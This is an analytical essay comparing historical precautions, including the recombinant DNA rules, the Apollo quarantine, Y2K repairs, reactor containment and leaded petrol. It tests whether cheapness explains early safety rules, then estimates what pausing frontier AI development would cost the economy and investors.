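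Private companies followed the guidelines to some extent, though no federal law required them to. By 1983, 51 of them had registered their safety committees with NIH, and several had asked permission to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria to make products such as insulin. They may have done so because complying was no longer much of a burden, or because they hoped to keep Congress and city councils from imposing stricter rules.

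The estimated chance of harm was falling while the burden of delay was rising. Under the test *p* × *H* × *e* > *C*, both changes justify weaker rules, so this case is poor evidence of which mattered more. The evidence about K-12 probably explains which restrictions NIH removed, since the exemptions followed its ranking of hazards. The burden of delay may better explain why the committee began looking for restrictions to remove within a year of imposing them.

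## The Apollo quarantine: cheap in money, costly to the mission

The Apollo quarantine was a precaution against organisms that most scientists thought did not exist, whereas the rules on recombinant DNA covered organisms that biologists were already making. The lunar surface has no air or liquid water, and its radiation and extreme temperatures would kill almost anything. But scientists had no sample to test, and a few thought the consequences of being wrong were too serious to ignore.

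Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, traces the warnings to 1960, when the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences recommended precautions against contamination from lunar samples. The astronomer Carl Sagan accepted that harmful organisms were extremely unlikely, but argued that any microbes the astronauts brought back might "multiply explosively" on Earth. In July 1964 the board held a conference with health, agriculture and military officials. Participants concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. Lunar organisms might kill life on Earth directly, or crowd it out as crabgrass takes over a lawn. The participants recommended isolating everything that came back and quarantining the astronauts for at least three weeks.

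### How health officials gained a say

NASA's staff in Houston hoped for a milder quarantine. Elbert King, one of their geologists, argued at a meeting in September 1965 that the Moon's surface was sterile and that only deeper samples needed strict isolation. James Goddard, head of the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in sheltered places, and nobody could. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, Goddard said that an effective quarantine would be justified even if it cost $50 million.

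Goddard's centre belonged to the Public Health Service, which had legal power to keep communicable diseases out of the country. NASA's staff asked whether the Service's officers would admit the astronauts if NASA treated them like earlier crews, and the answer was an emphatic no.

In January 1966 NASA began setting up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, with members from the Public Health Service, the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. NASA had proposed an advisory committee, but the regulators insisted on removing "advisory" from its title and wanted final approval over anything that might affect containment.

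The two sides reached a compromise in August 1967. The regulators agreed to take no action that might affect the lunar programme, such as refusing the astronauts entry, unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was a member, so it had a veto. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, except where the safe conduct of the mission required it.

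### What the laboratory cost

Astronauts and samples were to stay in the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston until tests showed they were harmless. NASA had first planned the laboratory to protect the rocks from Earth's air and microbes. In February 1964 its engineers proposed a single vacuum chamber, about 10 feet square, for this purpose, but the plan then changed repeatedly.

| Date | Plan | Estimated cost |
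|---|---|---|
| March 1964 | Facility for handling samples, without quarantine | $11 million |
| August 1964 | Larger laboratory with research space and quarantine | $14 million |
| February 1965 | Small laboratory for quarantine and radiation counting | $2.5 million |
| October 1965 | 86,000-square-foot laboratory, including crew quarantine | $9.1 million, plus about $7 million for equipment |

Carter reports an even higher estimate for the 1964 plan with quarantine: more than $23 million. The lowest figure came from a committee of outside scientists led by Harry Hess. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) suggests the scientists favoured a small laboratory partly because they feared NASA's own staff would compete with them for research on the rocks.

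The laboratory would have been expensive even without the quarantine, because NASA already wanted most of it to protect the samples. According to National Academies Press' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, quarantine added $2.6 million, raising the estimate from $6.5 million to $9.1 million.

In February 1966, a House subcommittee began hearings on NASA's $9.1 million request, which it rejected. National Academies Press dates the rejection to 24 February, but Apollo Explorer describes another hearing on 1 March and places the decision in the following week. James Fulton of Pennsylvania doubted that NASA needed a new laboratory when other institutions had suitable facilities. Donald Rumsfeld of Illinois suspected that NASA would return for "another $30, $40, or $100 million" to expand the laboratory. Both objected to building it in Houston.

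In the second half of March, NASA sent teams to eight existing facilities, and the teams reported that none could do the work without extensive modification. On 31 March George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, presented their findings, and the subcommittee restored the money. The Senate then cut $1 million, and in August Congress appropriated $8.1 million for construction. NASA saved money by reducing the floor area and installing one vacuum system instead of two.

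The special equipment arrived late and over budget, so the final total is uncertain. Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, written before the first landing, described a $15.8 million laboratory, which is close to the sum of the appropriation and the equipment estimate. NASA had asked for $5.012 billion for the 1967 financial year, with 60 per cent, or about $3,007 million, for human spaceflight. The laboratory's share of that year's request was therefore

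**$15.8 million ÷ $3,007 million = 0.5%.**

Apollo's costs were spread over many years, so the laboratory's share of the whole programme was smaller still. Even Goddard's $50 million would have been less than 2 per cent of the one-year figure. The calculation leaves out the laboratory's running costs, forecast at $1.6 million a year, and the cost of isolating the crew on the way to Houston.

The small sum helped the quarantine through Congress, but so did health officials' threat to turn the astronauts away and the fact that the subcommittee's chairman represented the Texas district that would get the building. Carter finds that no member of Congress would go on record against protecting Earth from lunar germs. The argument was mostly about where to build the laboratory and whether it duplicated others. Members might have been more willing to question the danger itself if the precaution had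 cost a tenth of Apollo's budget.

### Opening the spacecraft at sea

The laboratory could only contain organisms that reached it. NASA originally planned to lift the closed spacecraft onto an aircraft carrier and connect it to a sealed quarantine unit before anyone opened the hatch. In October 1966, NASA found that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the spacecraft in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean.

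Cabin air would also escape when the spacecraft vented to the atmosphere at 10,000 feet on its way down, and again after landing, when a ventilation valve would blow it outside so that the crew could breathe. The committee wanted tighter controls, and NASA objected to each of them.

| Tighter control | NASA's objection |
|---|---|
| Lift the closed spacecraft onto the ship | Hoisting it with the crew inside was too dangerous |
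| Filter the air after landing | Carbon dioxide and heat would become dangerous within about 10 to 12 minutes; fitting a filter in rough seas would endanger the recovery team |
| Filter the air during descent | The equipment would weigh about 30 pounds, which was too much |

The danger to the crew was real. Recovery engineers reminded the committee that the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when an earlier capsule sank. But some of these problems existed because NASA had considered quarantine so late. Mueller told Congress that NASA should have identified the need for the laboratory in 1961, not 1964. By the time the committee examined the recovery, engineers had settled the spacecraft's design. A filter or a stronger lifting point might have cost far less if it had been included from the beginning, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

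The schedule also mattered, because President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade. In April 1969 David Sencer, the committee's chairman, wrote to the head of NASA that if organisms could escape during the recovery, the rest of the expensive quarantine was useless. The committee had considered recommending a delay, according to Apollo Explorer. It asked instead for a filter on all later missions, and on the first only if fitting one would not delay the launch. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, complained that NASA was using the programme's "irresistible progress" to brush aside inconvenient restraints.

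In May the committee accepted a compromise. The astronauts would clean off as much lunar dust as they could before returning to the command module, the part of the spacecraft that would land on Earth. They would keep the air pressure higher there than in the lunar module, so that air would flow toward the lunar module and carry dust with it. On the 63-hour journey home, canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide would also trap particles from the air. The crew would put on isolation garments before leaving the spacecraft.

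On 24 July 1969, swimmers passed the garments through the open hatch and sprayed disinfectant around it. A helicopter took the astronauts to the carrier, where they entered a converted travel trailer with filtered air. Carter notes that the astronauts found seawater inside their garments, a sign that the garments had leaked.

### Breaches and assurances

In a full rehearsal in March 1969, no section of the laboratory completed its work without a break in containment. One NASA manager suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, which incapacitates people for several days, but his superiors objected and the committee advised against it. Nobody did a final inspection to confirm that NASA had made the changes the committee wanted. The people in charge of each area certified their own readiness, and the last of them signed less than 24 hours before the astronauts landed.

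During the Apollo 11 quarantine, two breaches sent six laboratory workers into isolation. After Apollo 12, a cut glove exposed 11 people, and some others avoided quarantine by leaving before the guards arrived. NASA's rules also put human life ahead of quarantine. If an astronaut had become too ill for the laboratory to treat, doctors would have moved him to a hospital, so a severe lunar infection could have ended the isolation when it was most needed.

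In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, Degroot (2023) used archival records to compare these preparations with what NASA told the public. NASA had assured policymakers and anxious citizens that organisms could not get past its safeguards. But federal officials privately agreed that if the Moon had microbes, Apollo would release them on Earth, according to a passage quoted in CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*. Degroot also found that for almost a year before the landing, tests had revealed critical faults in the autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam. NASA ran out of time to fix them. IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* quotes his conclusion that any lunar organisms "would likely have escaped."

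NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, a presentation by members of the quarantine staff, disputes this. It acknowledges a few leaks but maintains that none compromised the containment of the crew or samples. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. If a glove tears and the worker goes straight into isolation, the outer barrier may still have held. That defence doesn't apply to people who left before the guards came, or to air that escaped before the spacecraft reached the laboratory.

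### Why crew quarantine ended

Early in 1970 the committee reviewed the results of the first two landings. Given the conditions the astronauts had found on the Moon, it saw no further need to isolate crews, although it wanted biological tests on the samples to continue. The Space Science Board broadly agreed but asked NASA to keep the quarantine for Apollo 13, which was due to land in the lunar highlands, a different kind of terrain.

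After an explosion prevented Apollo 13 from landing, NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because that crew would bring back a deep core sample, which might differ from surface material. According to Apollo Explorer, nobody found signs of unknown organisms or diseases, and NASA ended crew quarantine in April 1971.

Astronauts and scientists had resented the quarantine from the start, so inconvenience may have been one reason the committee reviewed it. But the exceptions matched differences in what each crew would sample, which suggests that evidence determined the timing. Construction costs are unlikely to have been the reason, because NASA had already built the laboratory and couldn't recover the money.

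### Was a partial quarantine reasonable?

NASA's defenders can reply that officials thought the risk so low that it made sense to take the easy precautions and refuse the dangerous ones. In March 1966 Mueller told Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in 100 million, and at a later hearing he said one in a billion, but neither figure came from measurements.

Even at such low odds, a sealed recovery could have been worth some added risk to the crew. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If contamination would have killed everyone, odds of one in a billion imply 3.6 expected deaths. Suppose a sealed recovery would have removed a tenth of that risk, or 0.36 expected deaths. With three astronauts on board, sealing the spacecraft would have saved lives on average unless it added more than a 12 per cent chance of killing the crew. At Mueller's earlier odds, it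 would have saved an expected 3.6 lives, more than the number on board.

If the worst outcome were an epidemic that killed one person in a hundred, the break-even chance at the lower odds would fall from 12 to 0.12 per cent, and NASA's choice would look much better. The reply is therefore plausible, but it depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as how likely it is. In an interview for Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, Degroot described a tendency to prioritise likelier dangers with smaller consequences, which he also sees in climate change, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence.

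Sencer's objection also raises the problem that, unlike the paired barriers in genetic engineering, the recovery and the laboratory did not back each other up. Better barriers at the Houston laboratory could not have contained a lunar microbe that had already escaped into the Pacific. The partial quarantine still had some value because isolating the astronauts could have contained a disease that spread only from person to person.

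The reply is least convincing about the schedule. The committee was willing to do without a filter on the first mission but wanted one on later missions, even though scientists knew least about the first. Unlike a low estimate of the risk, reluctance to delay the first landing can explain that order.

It also cannot explain why NASA treated the laboratory and the recovery so differently, since both were meant to stop the same organisms. NASA accepted a multimillion-dollar building and three weeks of isolation for its crews, but it refused a 30-pound filter. The laboratory took half a per cent of one year's human spaceflight budget, which made it easier for Congress and NASA to accept the quarantine. The small budget share did not help at sea, where stricter precautions would have added weight, endangered the crew or meant a later landing.

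## Costly precautions taken early and cheap ones refused

Three other cases seem to fit the cheap-precaution explanation less well than the Apollo quarantine does. Americans spent about $100 billion repairing computers before the year 2000, and power companies put early nuclear reactors inside huge steel shells. But in 1926 a federal committee let companies keep selling leaded petrol even though other fuels could do the same job.

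### Repairing computers before 2000

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) arose because computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored each year as two digits. They expected the fault to disappear as owners updated their systems, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. But many of the old programs were still running in the 1990s and would confuse 2000 with 1900.

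The table gives estimates of what the repairs cost. The figures from John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, appear in Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). The others appear in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
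| John Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Even the lowest American figure comes to about $360 per person. Federal agencies accounted for only about $8.5 billion of that total. The true cost was somewhat lower than these totals because some owners bought new systems earlier than they otherwise would have.

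Congress did not order private companies to repair their computers. An early law required the Defense Department to buy products that could handle the year 2000, but the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* notes that the department could accept others if the vendor could fix them at a reasonable cost. For private business, the government relied mainly on disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies that fraud laws covered what they told investors about Y2K, and it took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. A law of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith. Banks could then find out whether their telephone companies were ready, and telephone companies could check on their electricity suppliers.

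Y2K was therefore a costly early precaution but only partly an anticipatory rule. The spending was also unusually easy to justify. Programmers knew what the fault was and could find it by reading the code, and the chance of trouble in an unrepaired program was often high. The date was fixed, which left little time to wait for better evidence. Most importantly, a company that ignored the fault would be among the first to suffer when its own billing or payroll failed. By contrast, the solvent manufacturer in the earlier example would have borne only 5 per cent of the harm it caused.

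Owners also continued repairs when the estimated cost rose. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed old and new repair estimates for ten large companies. AT&T's rose from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. The ten companies' combined estimates rose 77 per cent, from about $2.0 billion to $3.5 billion, using the midpoint where a company gave a range. If people took only cheap precautions, we would expect some of these companies to have cut back.

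People still disagree about whether so much spending was necessary. Hundreds of faults appeared after 1 January 2000, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the effort had been justified. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, agreed. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), he argued that corporate spending was independent proof, because boards would never have let their companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars.

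Horn's argument is weaker than it sounds. Directors who have to tell investors about their preparations may overspend to avoid blame, and boards that hear the same warnings can all make the same mistake. Sceptics can also point to countries that started late, spent less and had few problems. The committee found this "somewhat surprising". It suggested that those countries depended less on computers, borrowed American tools and experience, and in many cases turned their clocks back. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, added in the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that some people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems.

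Forecasters greatly overestimated at least one part of the danger. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery and other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001 per cent, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. But companies had to commit most of the money before they knew this. Whether or not they spent too much, they took an expensive precaution because they believed doing nothing would cost more.

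### Steel shells around reactors

A containment building is a gas-tight shell that traps radioactive material if a reactor fails. Before American engineers built such shells, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied mainly on distance. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe a formula that its Reactor Safeguard Committee had developed by 1948. The committee imagined an accident that released half of a reactor's fission products, the radioactive remains of its fuel, and worked out how much land to keep empty. For a reactor producing *P* kilowatts of heat, the radius in miles was

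**r = 0.01 × √P.**

This formula gave a radius of one mile for a reactor of 10,000 kilowatts, but commercial power stations would be much larger. The Dresden station, about 47 miles from Chicago, was to generate 180,000 kilowatts of electricity. If it converted 30 per cent of its heat into electricity, it would produce 600,000 kilowatts of heat. The formula would require an empty circle 7.7 miles in radius, or 188 square miles. At an assumed $200 an acre, the land alone would cost about $24 million.

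General Electric, which designed Dresden, instead proposed a steel sphere 190 feet across, at least half a mile from the nearest homes. Thorburn, Pursel and Sege (1957) explain in *Enclosure Section of the Hazards Summary Report* that the sphere had to survive the worst accident the designers thought reasonable, in which all the uranium fuel melted and a quarter of the zirconium around it reacted with water. The designers left the turbine outside, partly because this was cheaper for the same level of safety.

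Containment was a substitute for isolation, and utilities had good reason to prefer it. Long transmission lines were expensive, so they wanted to build near the cities they served. General Electric had set the precedent at West Milton, New York, where it put a prototype submarine reactor inside a steel sphere because Albany and two other cities were only 25 to 30 miles away. By 1956, the AEC's general manager was telling Congress that containment would probably replace or supplement isolation. The AEC issued no formal standard and judged each site separately, but nearly all the power reactors that Americans designed after that had containment, so it was a rule in the sense of a generally followed requirement.

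The shells were also a small part of the cost of a plant. Bullinger and Harrer (1960), in *Cost Study of a 100-Mw(e) Direct-Cycle Boiling Water Reactor Plant*, compared several layouts, all with the reactor in a steel containment vessel, and estimated that the building for the cheapest layout would cost $1.15 million. They kept the steel thin enough to avoid heat-treating the welds on site. If owners paid 14 per cent of that sum each year and ran the plant at 80 per cent of capacity, the building would add about 0.23 mills (tenths of a cent) to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. That is less than 3 per cent of the 8 to 9 mills they hoped the electricity would cost. The estimate covers the whole building, so it is only a rough guide to the price of containment.

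Leaving out containment would not have made nuclear power competitive either. *Power Cost Normalization Studies* (1960), prepared for the AEC by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy, put the cost of electricity at 11.19 mills from a 200-megawatt boiling water reactor and 7.41 mills from a coal plant of the same size. On the firm's assumptions, each $1 million of construction added about 0.1 mills. Containment would have had to cost about $38 million of the plant's $62.2 million to account for the whole difference.

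In 1959, the AEC proposed siting guidelines that would have placed larger reactors 10 to 20 miles from large cities, with an empty zone of half to three-quarters of a mile around each one. Companies objected that such distances were too rigid and might become fixed in the public mind, and the AEC withdrew the proposal. The companies had accepted a steel shell that let them build near their customers, but they opposed a rule that might have kept them away. Containment therefore supports the cheap-precaution explanation better than the size of the spheres suggests.

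It is less clear that containment was anticipatory, but the Safeguard Committee's method certainly was. Edward Teller, the committee's first chairman, said its trials had to be "on paper" because a real accident could endanger a whole city. Its first engineer thought safeguards should rest on experience and resigned after one meeting.

Reactors had already had serious accidents by the time General Electric designed Dresden. In December 1952, an accident at Canada's NRX research reactor wrecked the core and flooded the basement with radioactive water. In November 1955, part of the core melted in EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho. In October 1957, four months after the Dresden filing, a fire at a British military reactor at Windscale spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. The first two accidents proved that reactors could fail badly, so regulators no longer had to rely on theory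 alone. But neither had shown radiation injury to people living nearby, which containment is meant to prevent, so containment came after clear warnings of that harm but before the harm itself.

### Leaded petrol in 1925 and 1926

Car engines of the early 1920s "knocked" when part of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, which kept engineers from building more powerful and efficient engines. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley of General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. About three cubic centimetres was enough for a gallon of petrol, and filling stations began selling the mixture in 1923.

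In October 1924, five workers died after making the additive for leaded petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Workers also died at DuPont and General Motors plants, and New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925, its distributor, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, suspended sales. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming held a conference that month and appointed a committee of seven experts.

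A rule to protect the workers would have come after the harm, but the danger to motorists, garage staff and people living on busy streets was still only suspected. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial disease, warned that nobody could control lead across a whole country as they might in a factory.

The committee arranged tests on 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear case of lead poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926, it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, as long as companies followed safety rules when making and mixing the additive. It warned that damage might still appear after longer and wider use and wanted research to continue with public money. Sales resumed, but for decades the companies that made and sold the additive funded most of the research.

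Engineers already knew of other ways to prevent knocking. Midgley himself had demonstrated a blend of petrol and alcohol in 1921, and British motorists used benzol, a by-product of making coke from coal. Refiners could also produce petrol that knocked less. Each had drawbacks. Alcohol could separate from petrol if water got into the tank, Prohibition complicated the alcohol trade, and benzol was itself toxic.

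The price of these alternatives is harder to establish. Leaded petrol initially cost motorists about three cents a gallon more than ordinary petrol. To use invented prices, if petrol cost 20 cents a gallon and alcohol 40, a blend with 10 per cent alcohol would cost two cents more than petrol alone, and one with 20 per cent would cost four cents more, which is similar to the premium for leaded petrol. The historian William Kovarik has argued that General Motors knew of workable alternatives and preferred lead because the company could control and profit from it.

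But the premium was a selling price, and the lead itself cost less. Blending alcohol into all the country's petrol would also have required several times as much alcohol as American distillers then made for industry, and that demand might have raised its price. Americans burned billions of gallons of petrol a year, so one extra cent a gallon would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Drivers could probably have afforded the alternatives, but the evidence doesn't show that the alternatives were as cheap as lead.

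A ban would have hurt the companies that owned the lead business heavily, while its benefits would have been spread over millions of people, most of whom did not know they were at risk. In Wilson's terms, this is entrepreneurial politics, but those who called for a ban never gained enough support. The committee also asked whether anyone had shown harm, and tests on men with at most a few years' exposure could not reveal damage that took longer to appear.

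### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by what decision-makers apparently thought the precaution would cost. Some histories appear more than once because they involved several precautions.

| | Taken early | Not taken early |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Ban on CFC spray cans; lower containment levels for recombinant DNA; Apollo laboratory; reactor containment | Replacing leaded petrol in 1926, if critics are right about the price |
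| **Costly** | Y2K repairs; higher containment levels for recombinant DNA | Restricting other uses of CFCs in 1980; sealing the Apollo spacecraft at sea |

Several of these placements are debatable. Reactor containment would belong in the bottom row if we counted only dollars and not the burden of isolation. The CFC phase-out that governments did not attempt in the 1970s would move to the top row if we used later estimates of its cost.

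Precautions can come early even when they are costly. Y2K, in the bottom-left cell, is enough to show this for precautions in general. The higher levels of DNA containment are a better example of a costly rule, although biologists expected safer bacteria to soon make them less of a burden. The evidence that cheap precautions don't always come early is weaker, because leaded petrol is the only case in the top-right cell and its place there depends on disputed prices.

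Most accounts of early safety rules discuss only the hazards on which authorities acted early, and usually only the famous successes. A list of those cases can't show that cheapness makes early action more likely. Suppose there were ten early rules, eight cheap and two costly, drawn from 100 suspected hazards. If 80 of the hazards had a cheap precaution available and 20 had only a costly one, authorities acted on a tenth of each group, and cost made no difference. If the numbers were reversed, they acted on 40 per cent of the hazards with a cheap precaution and 2.5 per cent of the others. To tell which situation occurred, one needs to know how many of the 90 hazards on which nobody acted had a cheap precaution available.

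Those 90 are hard to find because a precaution that nobody adopted may leave few records, and historians tend to notice it only if the harm later appeared, as it did with lead. Fame also distorts the left-hand column, since a costly precaution against a danger that never materialised may be remembered as a waste of money, as Y2K often is, and left off the list of successes. The cases in the table are also a selection, so the number in each cell doesn't show how often cheapness leads to early rules.

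### Valuable technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace responds to the belief that a technology with enough economic value is impossible to stop. Her possible counterexamples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that can cause fatal heart disease. She guesses that all of them have substantial economic value and that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed their development or use. If she is right, people often give up large benefits for the sake of caution, which counts against the idea that safety rules come early only when precaution is cheap.

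Some of the technologies in Grace's examples are of doubtful value. She wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are useful. Nuclear power was about 50 per cent more expensive than coal on Sargent & Lundy's 1959 figures, so restricting it then would have cost little commercially, though this was less true later. She thinks that genetically modifying people would make a country more competitive, but any gain would be decades away. In the meantime, parents who want to avoid passing on a serious genetic disease can often have embryos screened.

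Fracking has been valuable, but banning it locally can be cheap. When New York State decided to ban it in 2014, the state lost jobs and tax revenue, but its residents could still buy gas from neighbouring Pennsylvania, where companies used the method widely.

The medical examples are stronger. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. She also mentions the many people who died while Covid vaccines went through the usual trials. We can't know how many lives an earlier strep A vaccine would have saved, but even a modestly effective one would have saved many.

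Both restrictions were partly responses to past harm. The strep A ban followed a trial in the 1960s in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, and governments had strengthened the general rules on drug testing after earlier disasters. Both still show that authorities will maintain a precaution even when its total burden is very large. Most deaths from strep A occur in poorer countries, outside the American regulator's responsibility. A regulator is also more likely to be blamed for a harmful vaccine than for the deaths that a delayed one would have prevented. These cases therefore fit an explanation based on who bears the burden better than one based on its total size.

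Grace's list has its own selection problem, because she searched for technologies that people had held back. Slow progress alone is also poor evidence that people gave up something valuable for safety, because a very valuable technology can sit unused for a decade without anyone restraining it. Grace's essay gives the example of penicillin, which she uses to show that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

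## What slowing AI development would cost, and who would pay

Frontier AI differs from most of the technologies on Grace's list because companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, and some of their leaders warn that it could cause a catastrophe. A *pause* would stop the development of more capable AI for a time, and *pacing* would slow it. People could keep using existing systems under either policy.

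Opponents of slowing AI development expect AI to make people much richer and healthier, so they argue that delay would mean losing too much money and too many lives. They also fear that China would use the time to overtake the United States. Others think these drawbacks are overstated, because existing systems already offer much of the benefit and Chinese developers rely on American progress. A third group accepts that the drawbacks are large but still favors slowing down, since even a small chance that AI kills everyone would justify an enormous effort to avoid it.

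People in this debate are often talking about different losses. Developers and their investors would lose profits. The public would wait longer for any benefits of better AI, such as new medicines. The United States might lose ground to China. Adding these losses together would be a mistake. A fall in an AI company's share price measures the profits investors no longer expect, but not what customers would have gained from its products. And part of what the United States lost would be a gain to China.

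### How much American growth depends on AI

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending on AI data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the five companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
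|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with American totals. The spending also includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate. Even so, the forecast for 2026 is far above the telecommunications boom's peak of about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s.

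Wachter and Wachter, citing the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the last quarter of 2025. The economy grew by 2.2 per cent, so AI investment contributed about 0.4 percentage points.

That figure is open to dispute because American companies import much of the equipment. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million for servers made in Asia. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP by only $40 million. Counting the investment alone therefore overstates AI's contribution to current growth. Subtracting the imports gives a better figure for this year but leaves out whatever the servers help Americans produce later. Because of these imports, part of the immediate loss from a slowdown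 would fall on factories abroad.

Current growth is a poor guide to the cost of a pause in any case, because most of the expected benefit lies in the future. Wachter and Wachter try to infer that benefit from what companies do. They assume that a company invests only if it expects the return to cover the cost, so a surge in investment implies that the company expects a surge in productivity. In their model,

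**K₁ ÷ K₀ = e^ξ × (Ω₁ ÷ Ω₀)^(1/(1−α)).**

K₀ and K₁ are the amounts of AI capital that companies want before and after productivity jumps by a factor of e^ξ, and α is capital's share of income. Ω measures how much the prospect of further jumps adds to the value of investing now. If that prospect doesn't change, the last term equals 1, and companies want their capital to grow by the same factor as productivity. Wachter and Wachter infer from the investment projected for 2027 that companies expect productivity in the AI sector to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

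That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to American growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for more jumps of the same size, with a 50 per cent chance in each of two years, because industry forecasts imply still more investment. Two more would make the AI sector almost 20 times as productive as at the start (2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7). In their abstract, they put the additional growth by 2030 at between 5 and 58 percentage points, though in their introduction they give about 40 for the most extreme scenario. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at which tasks AI could do, predicted that it would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

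The method works only if companies' expectations are sound. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily in the 1990s, and many of them lost the money. A company may build data centres because it fears losing its existing business to a rival. The spending could then make sense for each company even if the industry as a whole earned a poor return.

If the additional growth builds up evenly between 2026 and 2030 and a pause delays all of it by one year, output in 2030 would be lower by roughly 1.25 per cent of today's GDP at the bottom of the range and 14.5 per cent at the top. With GDP at about $31.5 trillion, that is between $0.4 trillion and $4.6 trillion for the year. If growth later resumed at the same pace, the economy would stay a year behind and a similar loss would recur every year.

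The main reason to think these figures are too high is that people might get much of the benefit from existing systems. During a pause, companies could still adjust existing models for particular jobs, improve the software around them and reorganise their work. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much growth would be lost under those conditions and wrote that he had not seen great analysis of the question. If businesses need several years to make full use of a new model, a one-year pause might cost them little, but a longer one would cost more as they ran out of improvements to make.

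Some of the disagreement also comes from treating every safety rule as a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* discusses proposals to require the biggest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and calls these "relatively cheap asks". They probably are, but that isn't evidence that a pause would be cheap, because these rules would barely slow development.

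### What investors would lose

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of a pause in AI development. He describes some of its assumptions as fairly arbitrary.

He imagined that job losses and AI accidents alarm governments in late 2027, and that an international agency enforces a two-year pause from the start of 2028. The agency restricts large data centres, companies cut their spending on training new models by 90 per cent, and AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. When the pause ends, governments keep some regulation, and AI improves at half the unrestricted rate. The table shows his estimates for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and for its parts.

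| Change in market value | At once | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
| Companies selling AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large data-centre owners, such as Microsoft | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
| **S&P 500 as a whole** | **−27.8%** | **−17.6%** |

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion, of which $12.7 trillion remains after a year. McCluskey assumes that markets overreact at first, so companies outside AI recover almost completely. When he varied how central AI is to growth and how much its value depends on training new models, the immediate fall ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent.

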